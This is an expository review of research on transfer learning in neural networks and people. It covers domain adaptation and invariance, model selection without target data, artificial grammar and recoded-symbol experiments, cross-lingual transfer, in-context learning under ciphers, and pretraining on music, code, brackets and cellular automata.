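Johansson and colleagues trace the problem to representations that are not invertible, meaning that they map different inputs to the same vector. Their main example can be restated with coloured figures. The source contains only red squares and blue circles, and the target contains only blue squares and red circles. Both domains are half red and half square, so a representation that keeps only shape has the same distribution in both, as does one that keeps only colour. Each allows a classifier with zero source error. If the correct label is the shape, the shape classifier is always right on the target and the colour classifier is always wrong. An adaptation method that has only labelled source pictures and unlabelled target pictures cannot tell which classifier is correct without a further assumption.

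The label depends only on shape, so the rule that connects pictures to labels is the same in both domains, but the rule that connects representations to labels can still change. In the colour-only representation, the vector for "red" stands for squares in the source and circles in the target. This can happen whenever a representation gives the same vector to inputs with different labels and the domains contain those inputs in different proportions.

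Johansson and colleagues derive another bound, with a separate term for this loss. The term is zero if the representation is invertible, but otherwise estimating it requires target labels. Requiring invertibility doesn't fully solve the problem, because an invertible representation cannot make two domains overlap if their inputs don't. Instead of equal distributions, the bound requires only that the source cover the inputs that occur in the target.

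Johansson and colleagues tested the difference by using MNIST as the source and, as the target, MNIST with more and more of the ten digits removed. The source covers this target completely, so ordinary training on the source should work well. But domain-adversarial networks did steadily worse as more digits were removed. Their representations still held most of the information needed to classify the target. When they froze the representation and refitted the classifier to target labels, the network did almost as well as one trained entirely on those labels.

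### Perfect transfer when the domain is readable

Matching the domains is therefore not sufficient for transfer, and the coloured figures show that it isn't necessary either. The table applies the bound to four representations, with red as the source, blue as the target, both shapes equally common, and $\mathcal{H}$ as the set of all linear classifiers. The probe's direction is again the difference between the red squares and the red circles.

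| Representation | Source error | $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ | $\lambda$ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(s)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(s,\ c)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(sc)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(sc,\ c)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A linear classifier can recover the colour perfectly from $(s, c)$, so the divergence is at its maximum. The bound then allows a target error of 100%, but the probe makes no mistakes because it gives colour no weight. The bound is the same for the product $sc$, where the probe gets every target example wrong. Choosing between the two representations by source error and divergence, the terms that need no target labels, would favour $sc$.

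The last two rows show how discarding the colour reduces accuracy. With $c$, a linear classifier fitted to both domains can get three of the four kinds of picture right, and a nonlinear one can get all four right by multiplying the two coordinates. Without $c$, every classifier misclassifies half of all the pictures, because removing the colour to hide the domain also makes it impossible to undo the reversal.

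Whether the domain can be identified from the representation is therefore not evidence about whether transfer will succeed. In a diagnostic experiment, researchers have target labels, so they can measure the target error and $\alpha$ directly instead of using the divergence as a substitute.

### Measuring invariance directly

A domain classifier compares two distributions, whereas the distance ratio of Speicher and colleagues, which they call sensitivity, compares two versions of the same input. Sensitivity is 0 for perfect invariance. If the colours of the two versions are drawn independently, sensitivity to colour is 0 for $(s)$, about 0.59 for $(s, c)$ and 1 for $(sc)$. It therefore separates $(s)$ from $(sc)$, which the domain classifier cannot do. Sensitivity alone still doesn't predict whether a probe will succeed, since $(s, c)$ transfers perfectly with a sensitivity well above 0.

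Measuring invariance on pairs requires an input and a transformed copy of it, and ordinary photographs rarely come with such a copy. Speicher and colleagues therefore built their own images from 61 photographs of objects and 867 backgrounds. Each object defines a class, and the images in a class differ only in the background and in how the object is transformed. The 18 types of transformation include rotation, hue change, and blur.

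In their main experiment, Speicher and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same 30 objects. One network in each pair saw the objects under three types of transformation, and the other saw them under three different types. Both reached similar accuracy on their training tasks. The researchers then froze the representations and fitted a new output layer to a target task, which used 30 other objects under the first network's three types of transformation. That network did clearly better in every comparison. On these images, matching the transformations usually mattered more than the architecture or the number of training images, which ranged from 1,000 to 500,000. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, the number of images mattered as much or more.

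With a refitted output layer, extra invariances did no harm. Networks trained on all the transformations in the target, with or without others, reached almost 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly when training left out some of the target's transformations.

Extra invariance hurts transfer when it removes information the target task needs. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to classify the photographs, a task to which the objects were irrelevant. They then froze the representation and fitted a new output layer to identify which of ten objects had been pasted. Accuracy was 15%, compared with 56% for a network trained on the photographs without objects. Training with irrelevant objects had made the first network less able to represent them, and its sensitivity to a change of object was 0.08, compared with 0.21 for the second.

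But the first network identified the same objects with 100% accuracy on a black background, so its low sensitivity on one kind of image did not mean that it had lost the ability to tell the objects apart in general. This evidence is limited because ten fixed objects on black are very easy to distinguish, but it is a reason to measure invariance in the domain where the claim has to hold.

Speicher and colleagues also measured how well invariance itself carries over. They trained a network for each of the 18 transformations and compared its sensitivity to that transformation with the sensitivity of networks trained on untransformed images:

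| Test images | Trained on the transformation | Trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Same objects as in training | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Invariance carried over to new objects almost without loss. Speicher and colleagues conclude that networks also keep a medium to high degree of invariance under larger changes, but the numbers for those changes are less convincing. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the transformation had an average sensitivity of 0.37, only 0.07 lower than the 0.44 of networks trained without it, and the reported spread around each average was 0.21. Without that comparison, 0.37 might look like substantial invariance.

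### Invariance in one class but not another

A network can also be invariant for some classes and not for others in the same dataset. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, used images of 49 kinds of handwritten Japanese characters. They made three versions of the dataset, rotating every image at random in one, varying the brightness of the background in another, and thickening or thinning the strokes in the third. They then removed training images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. Rotation affects every character in the same way, so a network could in principle learn from the large classes to disregard it in the small ones too.

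To test this, Zhou and colleagues measured how much the predicted class probabilities changed when they transformed a test image again. For all three transformations, the networks were much less invariant on small classes than on large ones. Showing the small classes more often later in training reduced the difference but did not remove it.

Small classes contain fewer characters as well as fewer examples of each transformation, and either could cause the trend. Zhou and colleagues separated the two with a control in which every class had the same number of original images, and larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies of them. The trend remained, so it was largely due to how many transformations the network had seen in a class.

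They also transferred the invariance deliberately, by training a generative model to produce varied versions of an image without using class labels and adding these versions to the training data. This made the invariance more even across classes. Accuracy averaged over classes rose from 42.2% to 50.0% for background brightness and from 39.5% to 49.2% for stroke thickness. The generative model could apply what it had learned from large classes to a class with five examples, which the classifier alone had largely failed to do.

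Speicher and colleagues found near-perfect transfer to new objects, which seems to conflict with these results, but the two groups measured different things. Speicher and colleagues measured the representation just before the output layer, in networks trained on equally common classes. Zhou and colleagues measured the output probabilities, in networks that had seen some classes a thousand times more often than others. A representation may be fairly stable under rotation while an output layer fitted to five examples of a class turns small changes in it into large changes in the output. Neither experiment tests this explanation. Until one does, a transfer test on frequent classes is weak evidence about rare ones.

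### Choosing a model without the target

*Domain generalization* is closer to a diagnostic test than domain adaptation is, because training uses labelled data from several source domains and no target data, not even unlabelled. But target data can still affect the result through *model selection*, which means choosing the architecture, the training settings, and when to stop training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that many papers did not report how they had made these choices, which left open the possibility that they had used the test data. They built DomainBed, a common set of tests with seven image datasets, nine training methods and three ways of selecting a model:

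- Set aside part of the data from each source domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- Leave out each source domain in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings that work best on average for the domain left out. This assumes that the target differs from the sources in about the way they differ from one another, and it requires at least two sources.
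- Choose the model that does best on labelled data from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this *oracle* selection. They include it for comparison and do not consider it a valid way to evaluate a method.

Oracle selection can raise target accuracy considerably even when no target examples are used in training. Suppose 20 training runs are equally good on the source, and their target accuracies scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 will reach about 69% on average. Reporting this as zero-shot transfer would overstate the typical result of source training by about 9 points. The same inflation occurs if researchers fit a probe to every layer of a language model and report the layer with the highest target accuracy.

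Selecting checkpoints on source data can also fail. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high accuracy on held-out source data often do poorly on the target. It attributes this to misleading correlations that the held-out data share with the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well. For example, if every square in the source data is red and no other shape is, a classifier that uses only colour can score as well as one that uses shape.

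Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, trying 20 randomly chosen settings for each method and repeating the whole study three times. Ordinary training on the pooled source data did as well as the methods designed for domain generalization, including domain-adversarial training. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on the domain left out of training, against 84.5% for the best earlier result they cite. Part of that advantage probably comes from their larger network, since they used ResNet-50 and most earlier work on PACS used ResNet-18. This supports their argument that differences between published results may have little to do with the method under test. The ranking comes from image networks of 2020 and may not hold for later models.

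DomainBed also prevents a less obvious way for target data to enter training. In the usual version of Rotated MNIST, the domains are different rotations of the same 1,000 digits, so a network tested on a new angle has already been trained on each test digit at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as a leak and give every domain its own digits. A probe experiment that presents the same statements in two prompt formats has the same flaw unless the probe is fitted and tested on different statements.

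## Recoding the symbols while keeping the rule

Photographs and sketches of an object share outlines and proportions, but in a task made of symbols, researchers can replace every symbol without changing the rule, so knowledge about particular symbols no longer helps. Psychologists used this design in the 1960s to test whether people who had studied strings of letters had learned a rule or only remembered letters. Their disputes about what the results meant apply almost unchanged to neural networks.

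### Strings in new letters

In an artificial grammar experiment, people memorise strings such as MVRXV and VXSVS without knowing that a *finite-state grammar* produced them. Such a grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter, and a string is grammatical if some path from the start to an exit spells it. The experimenters then tell people that the strings followed rules and ask them to classify new strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. People do this better than chance, although they usually can't explain much about how they do it.

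In 1969, Arthur Reber had participants memorise letter strings generated by a grammar. *The transfer of implicit knowledge across domains* (Dienes, Altmann and colleagues, 1995) reports that the more of these strings they had studied, the more easily they memorised new ones, and that the benefit was just as large when the new strings used different letters. Altmann, Dienes and Goode later replaced the letters with tones, so that M became the note c, T became d, and so on. Their participants memorised either melodies or letter strings, then classified both kinds without feedback and without knowing which tone stood for which letter. They did 9 percentage points better than control groups in the modality they had studied and 6 points better in the other.

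Many psychologists took such results as proof that people store abstract rules. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, argued that people could instead store fragments of the original strings and do the abstract work during the test. For example, suppose someone has studied MTVVVM and remembers only the pairs MT, TV, VV and VM. Given BDCCCB, they can look for a substitution that makes every pair familiar, such as replacing B with M, D with T and C with V. Redington and Chater showed that a model that stores only pairs and triples of letters can transfer much better than people do. A high transfer score is therefore not enough to tell whether the abstraction happened during learning or during the test.

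They also questioned whether transfer had occurred in many experiments. People typically classified 55–60% of the recoded strings correctly, and most researchers compared this with 50%, the score expected from guessing. But the few studies that tested untrained people had sometimes found scores of 56%, 57% and even 60%. Untrained people can learn during the test, because half of the test strings follow the grammar and its patterns keep recurring. They may also score above 50% by noticing a single pattern. In one widely used set of strings, the first two letters of a grammatical string always differ, and rejecting only the strings that break this rule gives 58% correct.

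An untrained group may be a poor baseline too, as Rolf Reber and Perruchet (2003) argued in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*. Suppose untrained people tend to accept strings with many repeated letters, and this habit is right only 45% of the time in a particular test. If studying strings of any kind replaces the habit with guessing, the trained group will score 50% and beat the controls without knowing anything about the grammar. Dienes and Altmann replied that, contrary to their critics' claim, comparing trained and untrained groups does not require assuming that separate influences on performance add up. Perruchet and Reber (2003) maintained their objection in *Why untrained control groups provide invalid baselines*. The objection applies less to a control group trained on a different grammar, because that group has also studied strings. Altmann, Dienes and Goode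 had used both kinds of control group.

Replacing symbols one for one also preserves some surface statistics, including the length of every string and its pattern of repetitions. For example, MTVVVM and BDCCCB each begin and end with the same letter and have three identical letters in between. People could transfer such patterns without learning which symbols may follow which. *The basis of transfer in artificial grammar learning* bases a test on a grammar that never repeats a symbol. If learners carry over the order of symbols and work out the new mapping, they should transfer as well from this grammar as from one with repetitions.

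The evidence from Altmann, Dienes and Goode suggests that participants learned something about the order of the symbols. After studying nonsense syllables, they classified sequences of unusual graphic characters and scored 58%, against 47% for controls. They did as well on sequences without repetitions as on the rest, so they must have worked out part of the mapping, although they were at chance when asked to state it. But Tunney and Altmann (1999), in *The Transfer Effect in Artificial Grammar Learning*, repeated the earlier demonstration and found that participants rejected some of the ungrammatical sequences by using a single cue. Some of what looks like a general ability may therefore come from one regularity in the test set.

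### Learning only the new symbols

Dienes, Altmann and Gao built a network that reproduces these results and described it fully in 1999. It is a *simple recurrent network*, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol from the current one and its previous hidden state. The network has separate input and output units for each domain, such as syllables or graphic characters, and a shared core between them.

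Dienes and colleagues first train the network to predict syllables. They then freeze the core and give the connections to and from the graphic characters random weights. During the test, only these connections change, as the network goes through each test sequence several times and tries to predict the next character. The network counts a sequence as grammatical if its last predictions are good. They report that networks with a core trained on the right grammar scored up to 10 points higher than those with a core trained on a different one. When the network was trained to match people's performance in the original domain, it also matched their performance on transfer.

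The core therefore contained something useful about the grammar, although the network still had to learn during the test. Refitting a language model's embeddings works the same way. A network with a separate input unit for each symbol must relearn in some such way to handle new symbols, because the gradient for a connection is proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from. If a unit is never active during training, its connections keep their random starting weights and feed random input to the core when the symbol appears.

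The psychologist Gary Marcus treated this kind of failure as evidence that such networks cannot represent abstract rules. In a 1999 study, infants heard syllables in a pattern such as ABA, where the first syllable repeats at the end, and later distinguished that pattern from others in entirely new syllables. A simple recurrent network did not. *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks* (Huang, Huebner and Willits, 2022) describes a 2013 reply by Willits, who found that the network's recurrent weights did encode the pattern, but that training had taught the network never to predict syllables it had not encountered. After a little training on the new syllables, the network learned sequences that followed the old rule much faster than sequences that broke it.

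Huang and colleagues looked for the same effect in images. They trained small networks to name the shape, size and colour of a figure that always appeared in one half of an 8-by-8 grid. When the figure appeared in the other half, accuracy was at chance. They then trained the networks on the whole grid. Some named every shape there correctly within 100,000 trials, whereas networks without the earlier training needed at least 600,000.

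Huang and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned abstract shapes and lacked only a way to connect new inputs to them. But the untrained networks in their comparison started with tiny random weights everywhere, so the previously trained ones may have had an advantage simply because their output layer already worked. Willits's comparison is stronger because the same earlier training preceded both sets of new sequences, and only one set followed the old rule.

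### The same grammar in new words

An and colleagues made both kinds of comparison in one experiment on T5-Base and GPT-2 Medium, two pretrained language models from 2019. The models had to translate sentences into a formal notation. In the target task, B, "Emma liked that a girl saw" becomes "LIKE ( EMMA ) CCOMP SEE ( GIRL )", where CCOMP marks the start of a subordinate clause. The source task, A, has the same grammar but replaces each content word with a different one from a word list. A sentence in A might begin "Soke incurve huave the soon upon", and its translation might begin "INCURVE ( SOKE ) LG UPON ( SOON )".

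The training data for B contain sentences with at most two levels of embedding. Some test sentences have up to twelve levels, and others attach a phrase such as "on a tray" to the subject, where the training data attach such phrases only to objects. Earlier work had shown that networks cannot learn the whole grammar from these training data.

An and colleagues also made a contrast task, C. It has the words and input sentences of A, but they reversed the word order in the rules that generate the output, so that "INCURVE ( SOKE )" becomes "( SOKE ) INCURVE" and the last clause comes first. They trained each model on A or C, fine-tuned it on B, and counted a translation as correct only if it matched exactly:

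| Model | B only | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 18.7% | 71.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-2 | 8.0% | 47.9% | 8.1% |
| T5 with random initial weights | 4.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-2 with random initial weights | 5.1% | 6.8% | 4.7% |

The first column shows that the models' original pretraining and the training data for B were not enough, so T5's gain of 53 points depends on A. Extra training in translation and practice with long outputs cannot explain the gain by themselves, because C provides the same amount of training, with the same words and equally long sentences, and does not help.

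Which part of the grammar the models carried over is less clear. Sentences in A and C follow the same input grammar, so a model could learn it from either task. C may also have taught T5 to reverse its output, which could have cancelled some real benefit, and the fall from 18.7% to 16.0% is consistent with this. The result shows that the relation between input and output order matters a great deal, but C differs too much from A in that relation to rule out other transfer.

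A and B also share some symbols, including the full stop and the brackets. In both tasks the opening bracket follows the predicate, whereas in C it comes first. A model could learn this bracket placement from A without learning the grammar. This probably explains little of the gain, though, because B's training data already have the brackets in the right places.

An and colleagues also tested two milder changes to the grammar of A. In one version, they reversed the words within each clause but left the clauses in order. In the other, they placed each clause inside the previous one instead of after it. Training on either version still led to better results on B than training on C or on nothing, and changes to the overall recursive structure hurt results more than changes to individual words. The first version differs from C mainly in the order of the clauses, so clause order must partly explain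 why training on C gives worse results.

A second experiment, by An and colleagues, changed the rule without reversing anything. They trained the models to evaluate logical expressions in which arbitrary strings stood for operations such as "and" and "or". The source expressions were chains and the target expressions were trees. They left each tested operation out of the main training data for the target, so the model had to use the meaning it had learned from the source. T5 averaged 70.1% without the source task and 88.9% with it. When the same strings had stood for other logical operations in the source, it averaged 71.2%. This experiment complements the grammar experiment by keeping the symbols the same and changing the form of the expression.

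The models with random initial weights scored over 98% on held-out sentences from A, but training on A improved their results on B by only about two points. High accuracy on new sentences in the old words therefore did not show that learning would transfer to other words. T5 reached 90% of its final performance on A about 48,000 steps before it did so on B, so a researcher who stopped training when accuracy on A levelled off would have underestimated how much could transfer. Why the original pretraining helps so much is a separate question, since pretraining on music or code can also help with language.

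An and colleagues also looked for the parts of T5 that carried the grammar. They removed each of its 432 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and found that only about a dozen mattered much more for the difficult test sentences than for the fine-tuning data. Freezing the 36 highest-ranked heads during fine-tuning on B raised accuracy from 92.8% to 96.6% on one set of words, while freezing 36 random heads left it at 92.9%. Freezing the same highest-ranked heads made almost no difference after training on C (13.9% against 14.4%). The gain on B is therefore unlikely to be a general benefit of freezing weights.

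### Languages without shared word pieces

Real languages allow a similar experiment, although they never keep the rule exactly the same. When An and colleagues repeated their design with natural sentences, the gains were smaller. T5's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 24.0 to 35.1 after the matching source task but only to 26.2 after the contrast task.

The best-known case is multilingual BERT, which Google released in 2018 and pretrained on text in about a hundred languages. Researchers can fine-tune it on a task in English and then test it in Spanish or Hindi, often with good results. This transfer might depend on shared *word pieces*, the fragments into which the model divides text. Related languages have many of these in common, along with names and numbers.

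K and colleagues (2020) tested this with an artificial language they called Fake-English. They replaced every character of English text with one that no other language uses, so Fake-English had the same grammar and word frequencies as English but shared no word pieces with it. Models pretrained on Fake-English and a second language transferred to the second language almost as well as models pretrained with real English instead. The researchers concluded that shared word pieces contributed very little to transfer.

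Artetxe and colleagues (2020) also removed joint pretraining. They trained a model on one language, froze everything except the embeddings, and learned new embeddings from text in a second language. The resulting model was competitive with multilingual BERT on standard tests. An and colleagues point out that such work had shown transfer beyond vocabulary but had not excluded other possible causes. They used their contrast task to address this.

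Later experiments limit the conclusion about overlap. Deshpande and colleagues (2022) altered English in several ways at once and found that losing the shared word pieces hurt transfer considerably when word order also differed. Fake-English has the same word order as English, so the model could match the two languages by position and context alone. This is harder between real languages, where shared words may help the model align the rest. Kallini and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained bilingual models with controlled amounts of shared vocabulary. Models with some overlap transferred better than models with none, and transfer generally improved as the overlap grew.

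These findings are compatible because overlap can help without being necessary. Successful transfer from English to Spanish may be partly due to shared spelling, so researchers should repeat the test with separate vocabularies before attributing the transfer to grammar or meaning. A different kind of evidence is needed to show whether current models use the features they share between languages.

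### Ciphers inside a prompt

All these experiments with language models involve training on the new symbols. A large language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Good performance is ambiguous here too, because the model may work out the task from the examples or recognise it from pretraining.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, separate the two by substituting words in the examples. In a *reversible* cipher, each chosen token (a word or part of a word) always becomes the same other token, so every "love" in a set of product reviews might turn into "today". If $h(x)$ is the right label for a review $x$, and the cipher $c$ turns $x$ into $x' = c(x)$, then

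$$h(x) = h(c^{-1}(x'))$$

so the original rule still determines the answer once the model undoes the cipher. In the *irreversible* version, each occurrence of a chosen token becomes a new random token, and nothing in the text allows the model to undo the change. Both versions alter the same tokens, and the words left intact give the same hints about the task. The difference in accuracy should therefore measure learning from the prompt.

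Fang and colleagues swapped only tokens of similar frequency, because models tend to do better on common words. They also chose example texts that contained the altered tokens of the test text, which gave the model a chance to learn what had happened to them. The table shows how many percentage points the reversible cipher gained over the irreversible one with 20 examples in the prompt:

| Task (share of the vocabulary altered) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
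|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews (50%) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon, sentiment of product reviews (60%) | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag, sentence completion (30%) | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande, pronoun resolution (10%) | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The differences are clear for sentiment and mostly negligible for pronouns. On HellaSwag, OLMo scored about 26% under both ciphers, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its score could hardly fall further. For Llama on Amazon reviews, the difference grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with fifty, as one would expect if the model learns from the prompt. The differences were no larger for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than for the 8-billion-parameter version.

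Absolute accuracy would have been misleading. Gemma classified 85.0% of the Amazon reviews correctly under the reversible cipher, but it also classified 80.8% correctly under the irreversible one, so it could have reached most of the 85.0% without any knowledge of the cipher.

The difference is good evidence of learning, but it doesn't establish that the models decipher anything. If "today" always replaces "love", it will appear mostly in positive reviews, and a model can learn to associate "today" with a positive label without connecting it to "love". The way Fang and colleagues chose their examples makes this shortcut easier. The irreversible cipher removes both the shortcut and the possibility of deciphering, because a token that changes at random has no stable connection to any label. A better comparison would balance the examples so that "today" appears equally often in positive and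 negative reviews, while its contexts still reveal which word it stands for. Any remaining advantage would then be hard to explain without some deciphering.

Fang and colleagues also examined Llama's internal predictions just before each altered word by decoding the activations of intermediate layers into a ranking of possible next tokens. Under the reversible cipher, the substitute moved ahead of the original word as the prompt went on, whereas the irreversible cipher produced no such trend. The researchers call these trends promising but weak. The substitute might also rise because it has already appeared many times in the prompt, and language models tend to predict repeated words. The irreversible cipher rarely repeats a substitute, so comparing the two ciphers does not rule out this explanation.

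### One rule in two encodings

A network's success may also depend on how researchers present the task, even when the game and its rule stay the same. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, using a game on a 6-by-6 board. An agent moves nine coloured shapes, one at a time, into four buckets at the corners. A hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. For example, each colour may have its own bucket, or the agent may have to use the buckets in clockwise order. The agent learns by reinforcement and loses a point for every rejected move.

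Mathew and colleagues gave the agents the board in two encodings. The *feature-centric* encoding uses eight maps, one for each colour and shape, so a red square is marked at the same place on the "red" and "square" maps. The *object-centric* encoding gives each piece its own vector, listing its colour, shape and coordinates. An agent typically needed about 32,600 moves to master the clockwise rule with the feature-centric encoding, and about 740 with the object-centric one. But it learned to put each piece in the nearest bucket faster with the feature-centric encoding (about 270 moves against 670), so neither encoding is better for every rule.

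To measure transfer, they trained an agent on one rule and then on another, and divided the number of moves it needed for the second rule by the number needed from scratch. A ratio below 1 means the first rule helped, and a ratio above 1 means it interfered.

With the object-centric encoding, whether learning one rule helped with another depended on the content of the rules. Rules about the order of buckets helped with one another, as did rules that assign colours or shapes to buckets. The second group is close to a recoding experiment, because "each colour has its bucket" and "each shape has its bucket" are the same rule applied to different features. Rules from different groups often interfered. Learning the reading-order and nearest-bucket rules first reduced the ratio to about 0.2 for a target rule that combined them. But some apparently unrelated rules also helped with this target, so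 large gains did not always come from learning its parts.

With the feature-centric encoding, transfer between similar rules was erratic. Agents already trained on the clockwise rule sometimes took longer to learn it again than agents starting from scratch. Because the trained agents had just mastered the rule, this failure cannot mean that they never learned it. Mathew and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned habits tied to particular positions. In a separate test, they trained agents with pieces on only half of the squares, and error rates rose from roughly 25–35% to 55–75% when pieces could appear anywhere. Huang's networks failed similarly in the unused half of their grid.

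Mathew and colleagues summarise their results as showing that feature-centric agents transfer more weakly in both directions, but one result does not fit. When the target combined colour assignment with bucket order, learning the colour rule first reduced the feature-centric agent's ratio to about 0.13, a larger gain than the 0.5 that the object-centric agent reached after learning both parts. The encodings also differ in the form of the answers as well as the input. A feature-centric agent chooses among 144 combinations of square and bucket, while an object-centric agent chooses among 36 combinations of piece and bucket. This may account for some of the difference in transfer.

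For the feature-centric agents, Mathew and colleagues regard interference between different rules as better evidence of abstraction than gains between similar ones. Better initial weights cannot explain why an agent learns more slowly. Interference alone is ambiguous, however, because an agent with any fixed pattern of behavior may explore too little and learn every new rule slowly. The object-centric results are stronger evidence because the same source rule helped with related targets and hindered others. Neither better initial weights nor too little exploration in general predicts that pattern. Mathew and colleagues made hundreds of comparisons with few independent runs, and they describe all of the work as exploratory.

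## Why pretraining on unrelated data can help

In An and colleagues' grammar experiment, the source task helped, but a contrast task that used the same words in the wrong output order did not. Yet networks learn language better after training on piano music, brackets or grids of changing numbers, none of which contain words. This gain may come from abstract structure that both domains share, or from weights that are easier to train than random ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers degrade the source data, the target data or the pretrained weights, and check how much of the gain remains.

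### Music, code and brackets

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), each to predict the next symbol in one source, such as music or Java code. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time, like a simple recurrent network, but has a separate memory that can hold information for longer. They then froze each trained network except for its word embeddings, which they refitted to Spanish, and measured how well it predicted Spanish text. Each source had its own vocabulary, so even a name spelled the same in English and Spanish needed a new vector.

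Their measure was *perplexity*:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigned to the $i$-th word of the test text before reading that word. Lower perplexity is better. A network that always divided its probability equally among 500 words, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 500, and one that divided it equally among the whole vocabulary of 50,000 words would have a perplexity of 50,000.

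| Source | Length in tokens | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, all equally likely | 100 million | 513.66 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 100 million | 493.15 |
| Piano music | 23 million | 256.15 |
| Nested brackets | 100 million | 170.98 |
| Unnested pairs | 100 million | about 170 |
| Java code | 9.5 million | 139.10 |
| Turkish | 100 million | 118.45 |
| English | 100 million | 85.30 |
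| Spanish | 100 million | 52.33 |

The embeddings can evidently learn a lot by themselves, since even an LSTM trained on random words reaches a perplexity far below 50,000. Realistic word frequencies in the source lower perplexity by only about 20 points. Music lowers it by more than 200, although the music corpus uses just 310 different symbols and looks nothing like Spanish. Measured in log perplexity, which training minimises, music closes 29% of the gap between random words with Spanish frequencies and Spanish itself, nested brackets close 47%, and Java closes 56%.

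Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that an LSTM reached practically the same perplexity on Spanish whether it was pretrained on an artificial source with nested structure or on one without any hierarchy. Both sources consist of "brackets", symbols that occur twice, first to open and then to close. In the nested source, the most recently opened bracket must close first, as in "a b b a". In the unnested source, each pair is placed independently, so pairs can cross, as in "a b a b". Music, code and language all have phrases inside phrases, but because the unnested source helps about as much, the gain on Spanish is not evidence that the LSTM learned recursion. As Papadimitriou and Jurafsky acknowledge, an LSTM trained on nested brackets may still have learned the hierarchy.

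The symbols in both sources follow Spanish word frequencies. In the unnested version, the distances between paired symbols also come from the distances between grammatically linked words in Spanish sentences. The word frequencies cannot explain much, because random words with the same frequencies score 493.15. The distances might explain some of the success of the unnested pairs, but the nested brackets perform as well without them.

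A simpler property of both sources is that every symbol recurs once. To predict the recurrence, an LSTM has to keep track of which symbols appeared recently. Ordinary text also repeats names and topic words, so a memory for recent words could account for part of the gain without any knowledge of grammar. A source in which symbols recur at arbitrary distances would help to test this.

In a sequence of independent random words, the earlier words contain no information about the next one, so training the baseline LSTM on such sequences teaches it to ignore earlier words. Freezing the LSTM then makes this permanent. Part of the 322-point advantage of nested brackets may therefore arise because training on random words made the baseline worse. Rolf Reber and Perruchet had made a similar objection to untrained control groups in grammar experiments. A frozen LSTM with untrained weights would have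 been a useful second baseline.

The results for human languages are harder to attribute to a poor baseline. All eleven other languages that Papadimitriou and Jurafsky tried were better sources than Java. For each language, they counted how many of 49 grammatical features, such as the order of subject, verb and object, differ from Spanish. The count explained 78% of the variance in perplexity across languages, although differences among the most distant languages no longer mattered. Related languages are alike in other ways too, but if pretraining only made the network easier to train, we would not expect Portuguese (perplexity 61.25) to be a better source than German (102.42).

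### Cellular automata and simple algorithms

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a short stage of training on artificial data before a language model's ordinary pretraining. The data are sequences of 12 by 12 grids in which each cell has one of ten values. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its neighbours. The rule for these updates is a small neural network with random weights. Every sequence has a different rule, so a model can predict later grids only by working out the rule from earlier ones.

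Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of sequences generated by automata. They then gave it new embeddings and trained all its weights on web text. Its final perplexity was 13.82, compared with 14.66 without the first stage. Using nested brackets in the first stage instead gave 14.36, and using an equal amount of ordinary text gave 14.69. Automata whose sequences were hard to compress helped most with web text, while those with more regular sequences helped most with code.

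Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sequences followed by a sorted copy or by a copy without duplicates. Adding 0.1–0.3% of such data at the start of training improved models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. To reach the same loss as without it, the models needed only 55% as much natural-language data, 67% as much code and 86% as much mathematics.

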